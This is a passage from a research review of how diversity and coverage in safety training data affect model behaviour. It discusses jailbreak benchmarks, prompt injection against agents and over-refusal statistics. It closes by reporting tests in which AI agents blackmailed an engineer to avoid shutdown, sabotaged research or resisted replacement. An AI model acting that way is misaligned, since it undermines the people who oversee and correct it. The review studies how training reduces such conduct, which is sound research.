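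The correlation also depends on the settings. On LLaMA, it fell from 0.97 to 0.55 without the rank weights, and to 0.76 with $\sigma$ in place of its square root. Yang and colleagues tested these settings on LLaMA, the same model as in the main result, so the 0.97 may partly reflect tuning, and the 0.90 on Qwen is a fairer guide.

Besides measuring correlation, they built datasets by repeatedly adding the entry that would raise NovelSum most. Models trained on these datasets scored 78.07 on AlpacaEval and 6.47 on MT-bench, compared with 75.47 and 6.18 for random selection. This shows that choosing data by spread can help, but the gain can't be attributed to NovelSum specifically, because the same datasets also had a higher mean pairwise distance and a higher Vendi score than any of the others.

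None of these results concerns safety, since MT-bench and AlpacaEval test answers to ordinary requests. The data contained only demonstrations, not preference pairs. The researchers also removed every entry shorter than 256 tokens, because short entries tended to be low in quality and far from the rest. Harmful requests and good refusals are often only a sentence or two long, so the same filter would remove much of a safety dataset.

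### Why other studies report different correlations

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, found an even closer relationship, with a correlation of 0.973 across seven datasets. Their method compares a dataset with a reference set and measures fidelity and diversity separately. Fidelity is high if every entry lies close to something in the reference. Diversity is high if the entries are also spread across the whole reference in the right proportions.

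To calculate diversity, the researchers find the cheapest way to move the dataset's entries so that they match the reference distribution, where the cost is the average distance moved. Call this cost $W$. Let $N$ be the average distance from each entry to its nearest reference entry, and $\kappa$ the average distance between two random draws from the reference. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}.$$

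Suppose half the reference lies at 0 on a line and half at 1, while all of the dataset lies at 0. Every entry matches a reference entry exactly, so $N$ is 0 and fidelity is 1. Half the entries would have to move a distance of 1, so $W$ is 0.5. Since $\kappa$ is also 0.5, diversity is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

Somebody has to decide what belongs in a reference set, which brings back some of the work of making a list. But the score can then reveal a missing scenario, provided that the reference contains it. Wang and colleagues checked this on academic papers and Wikipedia articles with known topics. As they increased the number of topics in a dataset from one to ten, its diversity score rose in all ten collections they tried, while fidelity usually showed no clear trend.

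They then asked a language model to write variations on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a public collection. The seven resulting datasets were about the same size, but the share of original problems used as starting points ranged from 0.1% (about seven problems) to 10%. Diversity scores closely tracked the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset, whereas fidelity had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Because the test problems came from the same collection as the starting points, this is strong evidence about covering a known kind of problem but no evidence about unfamiliar situations.

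In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) studied training data for safety detectors, which are models that flag bad responses. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it produce responses that were toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful to a source document. They used these responses in place of the real bad examples in a detector's training data. For each type of bad response, they trained 28 detectors on data produced with different methods and strengths of alteration.

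In the larger test, the highest correlation with the detectors' accuracy was 0.49, for the harmonic mean of three scores: how well a response showed the intended failing, how coherent it was, and how diverse the responses were. The diversity scores were based on vocabulary and repeated text, not embeddings. For unfaithfulness, including diversity raised the correlation from −0.05 to between 0.10 and 0.27. In a smaller test with 24 detectors, where the researchers altered only one layer of the language model, combinations of all three scores had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. Diversity seems to have helped a little, but these figures don't show how well it predicts accuracy by itself.

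Much of the gap between studies comes from how widely their datasets vary in diversity. Suppose performance depends linearly on diversity, with some random noise, and the correlation between them is 0.97. If the datasets had only a quarter as much spread in diversity, with the same relationship and noise, the correlation would fall to about 0.71. With an eighth of the spread, it would be about 0.45. Yang and colleagues created a wide range of diversity by copying entries, and Wang and colleagues did so by using as few as seven starting problems.

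The studies also differ in what varied besides diversity. Wang and colleagues produced all seven datasets in the same way and changed little except the number of starting problems. In Deshpande and colleagues' study, stronger alteration made responses show the intended failing more clearly, but usually made them less coherent and less varied. When all three causes change together, a diversity score can be useful and still correlate only modestly with the result.

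*From Macro to Micro* offers a closer check on the NovelSum study, because it also used sets of 10,000 demonstrations and tests of ordinary helpfulness. One language model had rewritten all the responses, which kept their quality similar. Mean embedding distance correlated with performance at only 0.11 when calculated on the instructions, and at −0.44 when calculated on the responses. Average response length correlated at 0.73. Mean embedding distance had predicted performance fairly well on the datasets of Yang and colleagues, so a high correlation in one study isn't a good reason to trust a measure on a new kind of data, especially safety data.

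### Using the model's own activations

A separate embedding model may also group texts in ways that don't matter to the model being trained. For example, it may place two attacks far apart because they are worded differently, even though they work for the same reason. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* for using the trained model's own activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. If two prompts produce almost the same activations, the model treats them as nearly the same situation, so training on both may teach it little more than training on one.

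One study collected 1,494 adversarial prompts from 32 papers on attacks against language models. For each prompt, it recorded the last-token activations from a layer near the middle of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an older and weakly protected model. In a two-dimensional projection of these activations, prompts from different papers overlapped heavily. A taxonomy with one type per paper would have 32 types, but the model may represent far fewer. The projection can exaggerate the overlap, though, since two groups that coincide in two dimensions may be far apart in others.

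To choose training prompts, Kang and colleagues kept 25 dimensions, which preserved 73% of the variation, and applied a simple rule. Given the prompts $S$ chosen so far, the next one is

$$\arg\max_{i \notin S}\; \min_{j \in S}\; \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert,$$

where $z_i$ is the reduced activation vector of prompt $i$. In words, the rule finds each remaining prompt's distance to the closest prompt already chosen, and takes the one for which this distance is greatest. It continues until the budget runs out. The researchers trained the model on the chosen prompts together with a fixed set of ordinary instructions, and counted explicit refusals on two benchmarks of 2,000 adversarial queries each. One was WildJailbreak, and the other combined techniques from known attacks.

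| Adversarial prompts in training | WildJailbreak, chosen by spread | WildJailbreak, random | Combined attacks, chosen by spread | Combined attacks, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing by spread won all twelve comparisons, but by small margins of 5 to 37 refusals, or 0.25 to 1.85 percentage points. Kang and colleagues give no error bars, but a rough calculation with 2,000 independent queries and a refusal rate near 24% puts the standard error of the difference at about 27 refusals. Even the largest gap is less than 1.5 standard errors. Winning all twelve makes luck a less likely explanation, although the comparisons aren't independent, because both benchmarks tested the same trained models. A different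 random sample or another training run might also have moved the results by a similar amount.

Collecting a few more prompts would often have helped as much as choosing them by spread. On the combined attacks, going from 90 to 100 random prompts added 110 refusals. Choosing the 100 prompts by spread instead of at random added 35, equivalent to about three extra random prompts. The method looks more useful on WildJailbreak, where 80 prompts chosen by spread matched 90 random ones. However, even the best model there explicitly refused only a quarter of the queries, and counting refusals doesn't measure over-refusal.

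The experiment also leaves the main claim partly untested, because Kang and colleagues compared selection by activations with random selection on the safety task, not with selection by text embeddings. They did compare the two for mathematics, where training on clusters of text embeddings brought no real improvement over random data, while selection by activations did. But the activation method used there found one direction in the activations and chose the examples furthest along it, which narrows a dataset. The paper's larger gains, up to 20% on one mathematics benchmark and 41% on another, are therefore better evidence for using the model's activations to select data than for making the data diverse.

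Activ
ation-based selection also has a problem in principle, because activations show which situations the model currently treats as alike, and the model may be wrong. Suppose a model represents requests from a worried parent and a stalker in almost the same way. The selection rule would reject the second as redundant, yet the developer may need both to teach the model to tell them apart. The measure is also specific to one model. In the mathematics experiments, Llama and Qwen organised the same data along different directions. A developer can still use the measure to choose data for a particular model, but a publisher could not print one activation-based score that holds for every buyer.

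### How a diversity score can mislead

Random strings raise the Vendi score towards its maximum of $n$ because they have little in common with real prompts or with one another. The even set of 1,000 entries scores 10, again assuming that entries of one type are identical and those of different types unrelated. Replacing 50 entries, five from each type, with unrelated strings raises the score to about 13.2. Replacing the same 50 with examples of a single new type of harm would raise it only to 10.9. A rule that always picks the most distant remaining entry can also favour nonsense, so anyone using one should filter for quality first.

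This makes the scores easy to game, even without nonsense entries. Yang and colleagues found that each measure gave higher scores to datasets chosen by its own criterion. A publisher who wanted to advertise a dataset as diverse could optimise one measure and report that one. Translating some entries, varying their format or mixing in unrelated subjects could also raise a score without adding any scenario that matters for safety.

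Changing the embedding model can reverse a ranking. With LLaMA's embeddings, a random sample of the whole pool used by Yang and colleagues had a higher Vendi score than a sample from WizardLM, one of the pool's three collections. With Qwen's embeddings, the pool sample scored only about half as high as the WizardLM sample. Some embedding models also place all texts much closer together than others do. Random entries from the pool had an average similarity of 0.37 in LLaMA's embeddings and 0.77 in Qwen's. A dataset with ten equally common types of entry, identical within each type, would have a Vendi score of 6.9 if the similarity between types were 0.37, and 2.6 if it were 0.77.

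Image data shows the same problem. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) calculated Vendi scores for sets of handwritten digits using three kinds of image feature. Of the nine kinds of set, thick digits scored lowest with raw pixels and highest with features that described the directions of edges. For the paper's chest X-rays, a radiology resident named the scanner as the main source of diversity, but adding images from a second scanner led the classifier to rely on a shortcut. Variety in a feature that should not affect the answer can therefore do harm, and an embedding score cannot separate it from variety in features that should.

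Scores also depend on the number of entries. If a source contains 1,000 equally common, unrelated types, random samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 entries would have Vendi scores of about 93, 560 and 950, even though the source is the same. Nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall as the sample grows, because the entries are packed more closely together. To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers therefore need to score random subsamples of equal size. Subsampling also reduces computing time. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that the time needed to compute a Vendi score generally grows with the cube of the number of entries, so doubling the size of a dataset can make the calculation take eight times as long.

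When developers measure the diversity of preference data, the largest omission is which response labellers preferred. Developers often embed only the prompts, so the score would not change if somebody reversed the label on every pair and the dataset taught a model to prefer the worse response each time. Embedding the prompt and both responses as one text might not help either, unless the text also records which response was preferred.

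Prompt embeddings can also hide the contrasts that prevent over-refusal. A selection rule based on distance might discard the question about killing a Python process as a near-copy of one about killing a person, although a model should answer the first and refuse the second.

One remedy is to embed the two responses separately and measure the diversity of their differences, preferred minus rejected. Each difference corresponds to the vector $z$ in the linear model of preference learning. Another remedy is to represent each entry by its gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* found that log-determinant distance correlated with instruction-following when calculated from normalised gradients, though it used demonstrations rather than preference pairs. Under DPO, a pair's gradient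 depends on both responses, and reversing the label reverses its direction, so a score based on gradients would at least depend on which response was preferred. The score would still include gradients from mislabelled pairs.

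## Experiments that vary coverage while holding size fixed

To test coverage fairly, researchers must train the same model on two datasets with equal numbers of safety entries but different ranges of scenarios, then attack both versions in the same way. Such tests are hard to arrange because a developer who adds a new kind of scenario usually adds entries too. Kang and colleagues held size fixed when they tested activation-based selection, and its gains over random choice were below two percentage points. Other researchers have defined coverage by type of harm, type of attack or source of risk. Developers can apply those results more easily, but only some of the comparisons hold size fixed.

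### Spreading a small budget across types of harm

Fine-tuning a model on harmless instructions can weaken its safety behaviour, so developers often mix in safety examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which examples to add. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (2023) on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. A language model had labelled the pool using the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The researchers compared random draws with draws that took equal numbers from each category. A third method also drew evenly across categories, but accepted only clear refusals of harmful requests.

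Each model received a harm score, averaged over 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Each was also tested for its attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a benchmark whose harder prompts disguise harmful requests with known attack techniques. Without any safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and the attack success rate about 58%.

| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, even | Harm score, even refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, even | Attack success, even refusals |
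|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 50.73% ± 2.48 | 49.49% ± 1.84 | 46.94% ± 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 38.67% ± 3.32 | 37.06% ± 4.50 | 31.42% ± 4.09 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 27.39% ± 3.67 | 23.40% ± 1.08 | 20.39% ± 2.95 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 14.36% ± 2.13 | 13.32% ± 1.94 | 11.87% ± 1.49 |
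| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 10.54% ± 1.40 | 10.69% ± 0.78 | 9.82% ± 1.04 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 8.70% ± 0.91 | 8.42% ± 0.61 | 7.79% ± 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 7.12% ± 0.88 | 6.37% ± 0.61 | 6.25% ± 0.73 |

The even spread beat the random draw in twelve of fourteen comparisons, tied in one (the harm score at 500) and did slightly worse in one (attack success at 350). The two methods' intervals overlap at every size, though only just at 150 examples. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. If these are 95% intervals, both gaps at 150 and the harm gap at 1,000 are slightly too large to attribute to chance. With fourteen comparisons, one or two gaps that large might occur by chance, but the consistent direction makes a small real advantage the most likely explanation.

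The advantage of the even spread can also be expressed as a number of extra random examples. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the harm score by 0.53, or about 0.005 per example, so the gap of 0.16 at 150 is worth about 30 more random examples. The estimate based on attack success rate is almost the same. The even spread was also worth about 30 examples at 250, but only three to seven at 50 and 100. A developer with 150 random examples who could cheaply collect 20% more would have done about as well without sorting anything by type of harm.

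The effect was small partly because the pool was broad, so random draws from it were broad too. A category that made up 5% of the pool would supply seven or eight of 150 random examples on average, while an even spread over 14 categories would supply ten or eleven. The experiment therefore compares a broad sample with a slightly more balanced one, and provides little evidence about how either would compare with 150 examples that all involve fraud. Large samples also resemble each other because the pool is small. Two separate random draws of 1,000 from its 2,483 examples would share about 400. However, the harm test favors an even spread, since its prompts cover the same 14 categories that guided the selection.

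Choosing clear refusals brought a separate gain. Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the pool into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless ones. In a preliminary test that drew 50 random examples from one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests worked best. In the main experiment with 100 examples, spreading them evenly across topics lowered attack success by 1.6 points, and restricting the even spread to refusals lowered it by another 5.6. With 150 examples, the reductions were 4.0 and 3.0 points. So with the smallest budgets, the kind of response mattered more than the balance of topics. However, the results for this pool include no random draws of more than 50 examples from refusals alone, so they don't show whether larger sets of refusals would have worked as well without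 the even spread.

Another of their selection methods tests the effect of variety within categories. It takes equal numbers of examples from each type of harm but always picks the most typical ones, whose embeddings are closest to the category's average. With 100 examples, it did much better than a random draw, with an attack success rate of 28.6% against 38.7%. With 350, 500 and 1,000 examples, it did worse than random on both tests, and at 1,000 its attack success rate was 8.7% against 7.1%. The method always picks the same examples, and only one figure is reported for each size, so any one of these results may be noise. The reversal is more credible because it appears at three sizes and on both tests. It suggests that a developer should collect typical examples first and unusual ones later, and that a dataset can be perfectly balanced across harm categories but still too narrow within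 them.

Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, using 50 and 100 examples. Refusals spread evenly across topics gave a lower harm score than random examples in all eight cases, by 0.02 to 0.23. This comparison changes both the type of response and the balance of topics, so it supports making the two changes together, but the improvement can't be attributed to coverage alone.

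### Two sources of risk against eight

A stronger test compares a deliberately narrow dataset with a broad one of the same size. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a guard model, which checks an AI agent's actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, before the agent carries them out. They trained one version on two sources of risk: malicious instructions from the user, and instructions an attacker has hidden in outside content such as a web page. They trained another on all eight sources in ATBench, a benchmark of agent behaviour, with the same number of examples and the same settings. The table gives each version's accuracy at telling safe behaviour from unsafe.

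| Training data | Accuracy on the two sources | Accuracy on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Two sources of risk | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Eight sources of risk | 82.2% | 76.8% |

The eight-source dataset beat the two-source one by 5.9 points on the first two sources and by only 1.9 on the other six. If the sources of risk were independent, as in the first row of the earlier worked example, it would have done worse on the first two, because it had fewer examples of them, and much better on the other six. But training on two sources had already added 25.3 points on the other six, compared with 27.2 from training on all eight.

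The most likely explanation is that most of what the guard has to learn is common to all the sources. Variety may then help by making it harder for the guard to rely on accidental features of one kind of attack, which would also improve its judgement of familiar attacks. A score that counts missing types would not predict this benefit, because it doesn't come from filling gaps. The results have no error bars, so the 1.9-point difference may be noise. They also come from a classifier of actions, and a language model that has to produce good responses might behave differently.

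In another test with equal numbers of training examples, Zheng and colleagues included harmless tasks that used the same tools as the dangerous ones. This raised the guard's F1 score on a benchmark of harmful tool use from 69.2 to 75.2. (F1 combines the share of flagged actions that are unsafe with the share of unsafe actions that the guard flags.) Without these tasks, a guard can learn to treat the tool itself as a sign of danger. The harmless tasks evidently helped more than the entries they replaced, although they would not increase coverage measured by a list of harm types.

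### Small sets from broad pools

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety dataset of only 1,000 entries that makes models much safer on common tests. The team gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight harm categories. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, then wrote reasoning and an answer for each instruction, guided by a written policy for its category. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 entries got full marks on all three.

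The last step reduced these to 1,000 by balancing them. For each entry $x$, the researchers calculated

$$p_s(x)\,p_c(x),$$

where $p_s$ is the share of the current dataset that comes from the entry's source and $p_c$ is the share that belongs to its harm category. They repeatedly removed the entry with the highest product, sparing any entry whose source or category had a below-average share. An entry from a source with 30% of the data, in a category with 20%, has a product of 0.06 and would go before one with a product of 0.04. The final set is more even than the original 41,000, though still not uniform, because some categories had few entries with full marks.

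The researchers fine-tuned two small reasoning models on several datasets and measured the share of safe responses, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Training data | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random entries | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 entries | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 entries with medium quality scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
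| STAR-1 without the written reasoning | 54.1% | 79.2% |
| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as much data from SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models, added only 3.5 to 5.2 points, so size is a poor guide here. Higher quality scores added 9.4 to 14.3 points, and written reasoning added even more. None of these rows isolates the balancing step, which would require comparing the final 1,000 entries with 1,000 random ones from the 2,368 with full marks. Because the quality filter removed 94% of the entries, it may also have changed the mix of harms, so the set with medium scores may differ from STAR-1 in balance as well as quality. Wang and colleagues present diversity as one of three principles behind the dataset, but their experiments support only the other two, careful reasoning and strict filtering.

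Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, found that an even smaller set could be enough. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then answer or refuse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 of the dataset's 80,426 entries, and the 500-entry subset gave performance comparable to that of the full dataset.

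As with the selections from UltraFeedback, a small sample of a broad dataset can still be broad. A sample of 500 entries from this dataset would include, on average, 77 plainly harmful prompts, 142 harmful prompts disguised by an attack, 101 plainly harmless prompts, and 181 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. So most entries were redundant, but 500 entries of one type might not have worked as well. The amount of training also differed, since the small subsets got fifteen passes in smaller batches and the full dataset got two.

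In a separate test, Cao and colleagues varied the range of attacks in the training data, but the datasets also differed in size. One model trained on about 63,000 entries whose disguised prompts all came from a single collection, WildJailbreak. The other trained on the full 80,000, which also include prompts from three automated attack methods. Both models were tested against two attacks they had not seen in training. Against TAP, the first model gave unsafe responses 25.6% of the time and the second 14.4%. Against ReNeLLM, the rates were 26.2% and 15.3%.

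The second model had more kinds of attack and 27% more entries, so the comparison alone can't separate the two causes. The subset experiment makes the new attacks a better explanation than the extra size, because if 500 entries work about as well as 80,000, another 17,000 of a familiar kind should add very little. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the subset experiment did not include TAP or ReNeLLM. TAP also resembles PAIR, one of the added attack methods, in that both adjust their prompts in response to the target model's answers. The researchers could have separated the two causes by removing 17,000 WildJailbreak entries at random when they added the new ones.

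*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) varied the amount and mix of data without deliberately changing its range. Its method trains a model on responses that the model generates during training. A frozen copy of the model, prompted to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, supplies the corrections. The paper compares this method with ThinkSafe, which trains on a fixed set of the model's own responses. The comparison uses a composite safety score, equal to 100% minus the average of three rates of harmful responses and two rates of over-refusal.

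The new method scored higher in every test using 10% to 100% of a set of 40,000 prompts, by an average of 6.6 points for one small model and 7.6 for another. Other tests combined 8 to 128 harmful prompts with one, two, five or ten times as many harmless ones, and the new method scored higher in 46 of 48 cases. All the experiments used only one random seed. None of them removed a type of harm, so they don't directly test the effect of coverage. But changing the training method while keeping the same prompts changed the score by more than most of the differences between an even spread and a random draw. A developer comparing two datasets therefore has to train both models in exactly the same way.

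Coverage can also mean the variety of perturbations applied to a model during training. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) push a model towards harmful responses by adding vectors to its internal activity, and train it to refuse anyway. Training with the 64 most dissimilar vectors made the model about as robust as training with all 512, and both worked better than repeatedly using a single vector aimed at one fixed harmful response. The prompts were the same throughout, so this is evidence about the variety of perturbations, not the variety of data. There was also no comparison with 64 random vectors, which might have worked just as well.

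### The cost in refused harmless requests

More safety data can make a model refuse too much. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added refusals to the training data, while the safety gains shrank. Going from 50 to 100 random examples lowered attack success by 12.1 points, but going from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by only 1.6. Restricting the data to refusals of harmful requests may worsen over-refusal, because it leaves no examples of harmless requests being answered normally.

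Models trained on STAR-1 also refused too many harmless prompts that looked dangerous. On a test of such prompts, two of these models averaged 68.9%, where full answers count as one and partial refusals as a half. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests in STAR-1 as similar but harmless ones, and added up to 915 of these with helpful answers. The score rose to 78.1%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The added entries nearly doubled the dataset, so this comparison doesn't hold size fixed either. But the extra size probably doesn't explain the improvement, since adding more refusals tends to increase over-refusal.

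Safety training can reduce over-refusal. In the Answer-Then-Check dataset, 56% of the entries are harmless, and most of those resemble attacks. On three tests of harmless prompts, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6.7% on average, and the version trained on the dataset refused 5.0%. The checking step probably contributed to this drop, because a summary of the intended answer can show that an alarming question has a harmless answer.

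The responses can matter as much as the mix of prompts. Fu and colleagues report results for three methods that drew on the same collection of prompts to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After training on another model's responses, the model refused 3.0% of one set of harmless prompts and gave harmful responses to 46.7% of harmful prompts, averaged over three benchmarks. Those rates were 24.4% and 19.0% after ThinkSafe, and 7.6% and 15.4% after Fu and colleagues' own method.

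They also trained the same model on 96 harmful prompts with between 96 and 960 harmless ones. Over-refusal on that set of harmless prompts averaged 23.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points across the mixes. Harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, averaged 5.1% and varied by only 1.3 points. The proportion of harmless prompts mainly affected over-refusal in this model, but both rates varied widely in a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters. A matched test of coverage should therefore fix the share of harmless entries as well as the total.

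### Budgets at which an even spread helps

The matched comparisons support a modest benefit from coverage, which depends on the number of examples. Pham and colleagues found that with 50 to 100 safety examples, spreading them evenly did not help much, and choosing clear refusals was the better use of effort. With 150 to 250 examples, an even spread helped about as much as adding 30 examples. With 350 or more, a random draw from the same broad pool did nearly as well as an even spread.

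Probability explains part of this pattern. If a type of harm makes up 2% of the pool, a random draw misses it about 36% of the time at 50 examples, 5% at 150 and less than 0.1% at 350. Once a random draw reliably includes every type on a short list, balancing can only adjust the proportions. At 50 examples, random draws do leave gaps, but an even spread fills each gap with only three or four examples, which may be too few to teach the model much.

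The threshold is much higher for rarer scenarios. For a type with a 0.1% share, it takes about 3,000 random examples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Average scores can hide such gaps, so the near-tie at 350 or more examples is weak evidence that developers can ignore rare scenarios at those sizes.

The best evidence here at equal size for a truly narrow dataset is the test by Zheng and colleagues. Breadth helped by two to six points, and much of the protection carried over from two sources of risk to the other six. Most of the experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may need fewer examples of each type. The theoretical case for coverage is mainly about preference pairs, which none of the matched comparisons used, so its central prediction still needs a direct test at equal size.

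## Whether broad training data protects in situations it does not cover

Every alignment dataset leaves out most of the situations a model will encounter, because users make requests that nobody predicted and developers connect models to new tools. The case for coverage is therefore much stronger if a broad dataset also improves behaviour in situations it omits. Some experiments suggest that it does, but the quality of the training responses often made a larger difference than breadth, and behaviour learned from narrow data sometimes carried over to very different situations.

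### Anthropic's work on blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic placed leading AI models in fictional companies as agents, which act through tools such as email. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic changed the training of its Claude models in response, and conclude that the main cause was a gap in coverage. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, and the models did not reliably apply those lessons when working as agents. Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly acting as it expected fictional AIs to act.

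The researchers ran many of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests that give a model an incentive to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first tried training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. The misalignment rate fell only to 15%.

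The researchers then generated better responses to this kind of scenario by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that gives a model its role. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the transcripts still resisted the temptation, but was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on these responses reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. Results were similar when they limited each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of entries doesn't explain the improvement.

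Their most efficient dataset was quite different, consisting of chats in which a human faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, explains what the staff should find out first, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The AI in these chats has no tools and faces no temptation itself.

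| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with responses that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice about other people's dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

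The advice data matched the larger set of test-like scenarios with about 1/28 of the tokens. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of the small and large test-like sets.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in the models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

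### Breadth or better responses

Switching from test-like scenarios to advice changed several things at once, including who faced the dilemma, the range of subjects and how Claude wrote the responses. Kutasov and colleagues removed some steps from the process that produced the advice data to find out which ones mattered.

In that process, Claude listed principles from its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. It then invented several types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type. After revising the prompts, Claude wrote a response to each one, reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it.

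Skipping the revision of the prompts left the misalignment rate at 2%, within the margin of error of the full process. Skipping the final rewrite of the responses raised it to 19%, close to the original 22%. The scenarios still covered the same range, so their breadth did little to reduce misalignment without the rewritten responses. Even the unrewritten responses came from a prompt that encouraged Claude to follow the constitution, so the model was evidently very sensitive to differences that would not show up in a count of scenarios or even a simple check for bad behaviour.

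The drop from 15% to 3% also came from better responses, this time on a narrow set of scenarios. Both results support judging a dataset by what a model learns from each entry. They don't show that the range of the advice data was unimportant, because the researchers did not try training on rewritten responses to only a few kinds of dilemma.

They tested breadth more directly in reinforcement learning. Their basic training environments covered many topics, but usually gave the model a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of these environments without changing the user's requests. The tools were never useful, and a human was always present, so the new environments were still unlike the tests of agents. Mixing them in made the model improve on those tests faster, by a small but significant amount.

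This is good evidence that breadth of setting can help in situations the data does not cover. Both versions would get the same coverage score if coverage were measured by harm type, because the requests were the same. But part of the gain may have come from harder examples, since the new system prompts were also more complex, and some described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable.

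Developers can also try to change how a model behaves by default in situations its alignment data does not cover. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large, carefully constructed set of these documents reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The best documents about the constitution either imitated ordinary writing, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed it freely. The researchers think that variety of format helped, though they did not test it separately from the documents' content.

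Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used similar documents to show how little a set of demonstrations may determine about a model's behavior in other situations. They gave two copies of a small Llama model different explanations for the same preferences in cheese. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats' coverage was the same by any measure, yet the models behaved differently on subjects the chats never mentioned.

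The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on documents about how an AI should regard its own replacement, then on simple chats without tools. When the models were tested as email agents that might be replaced, their misalignment rates fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. Training on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

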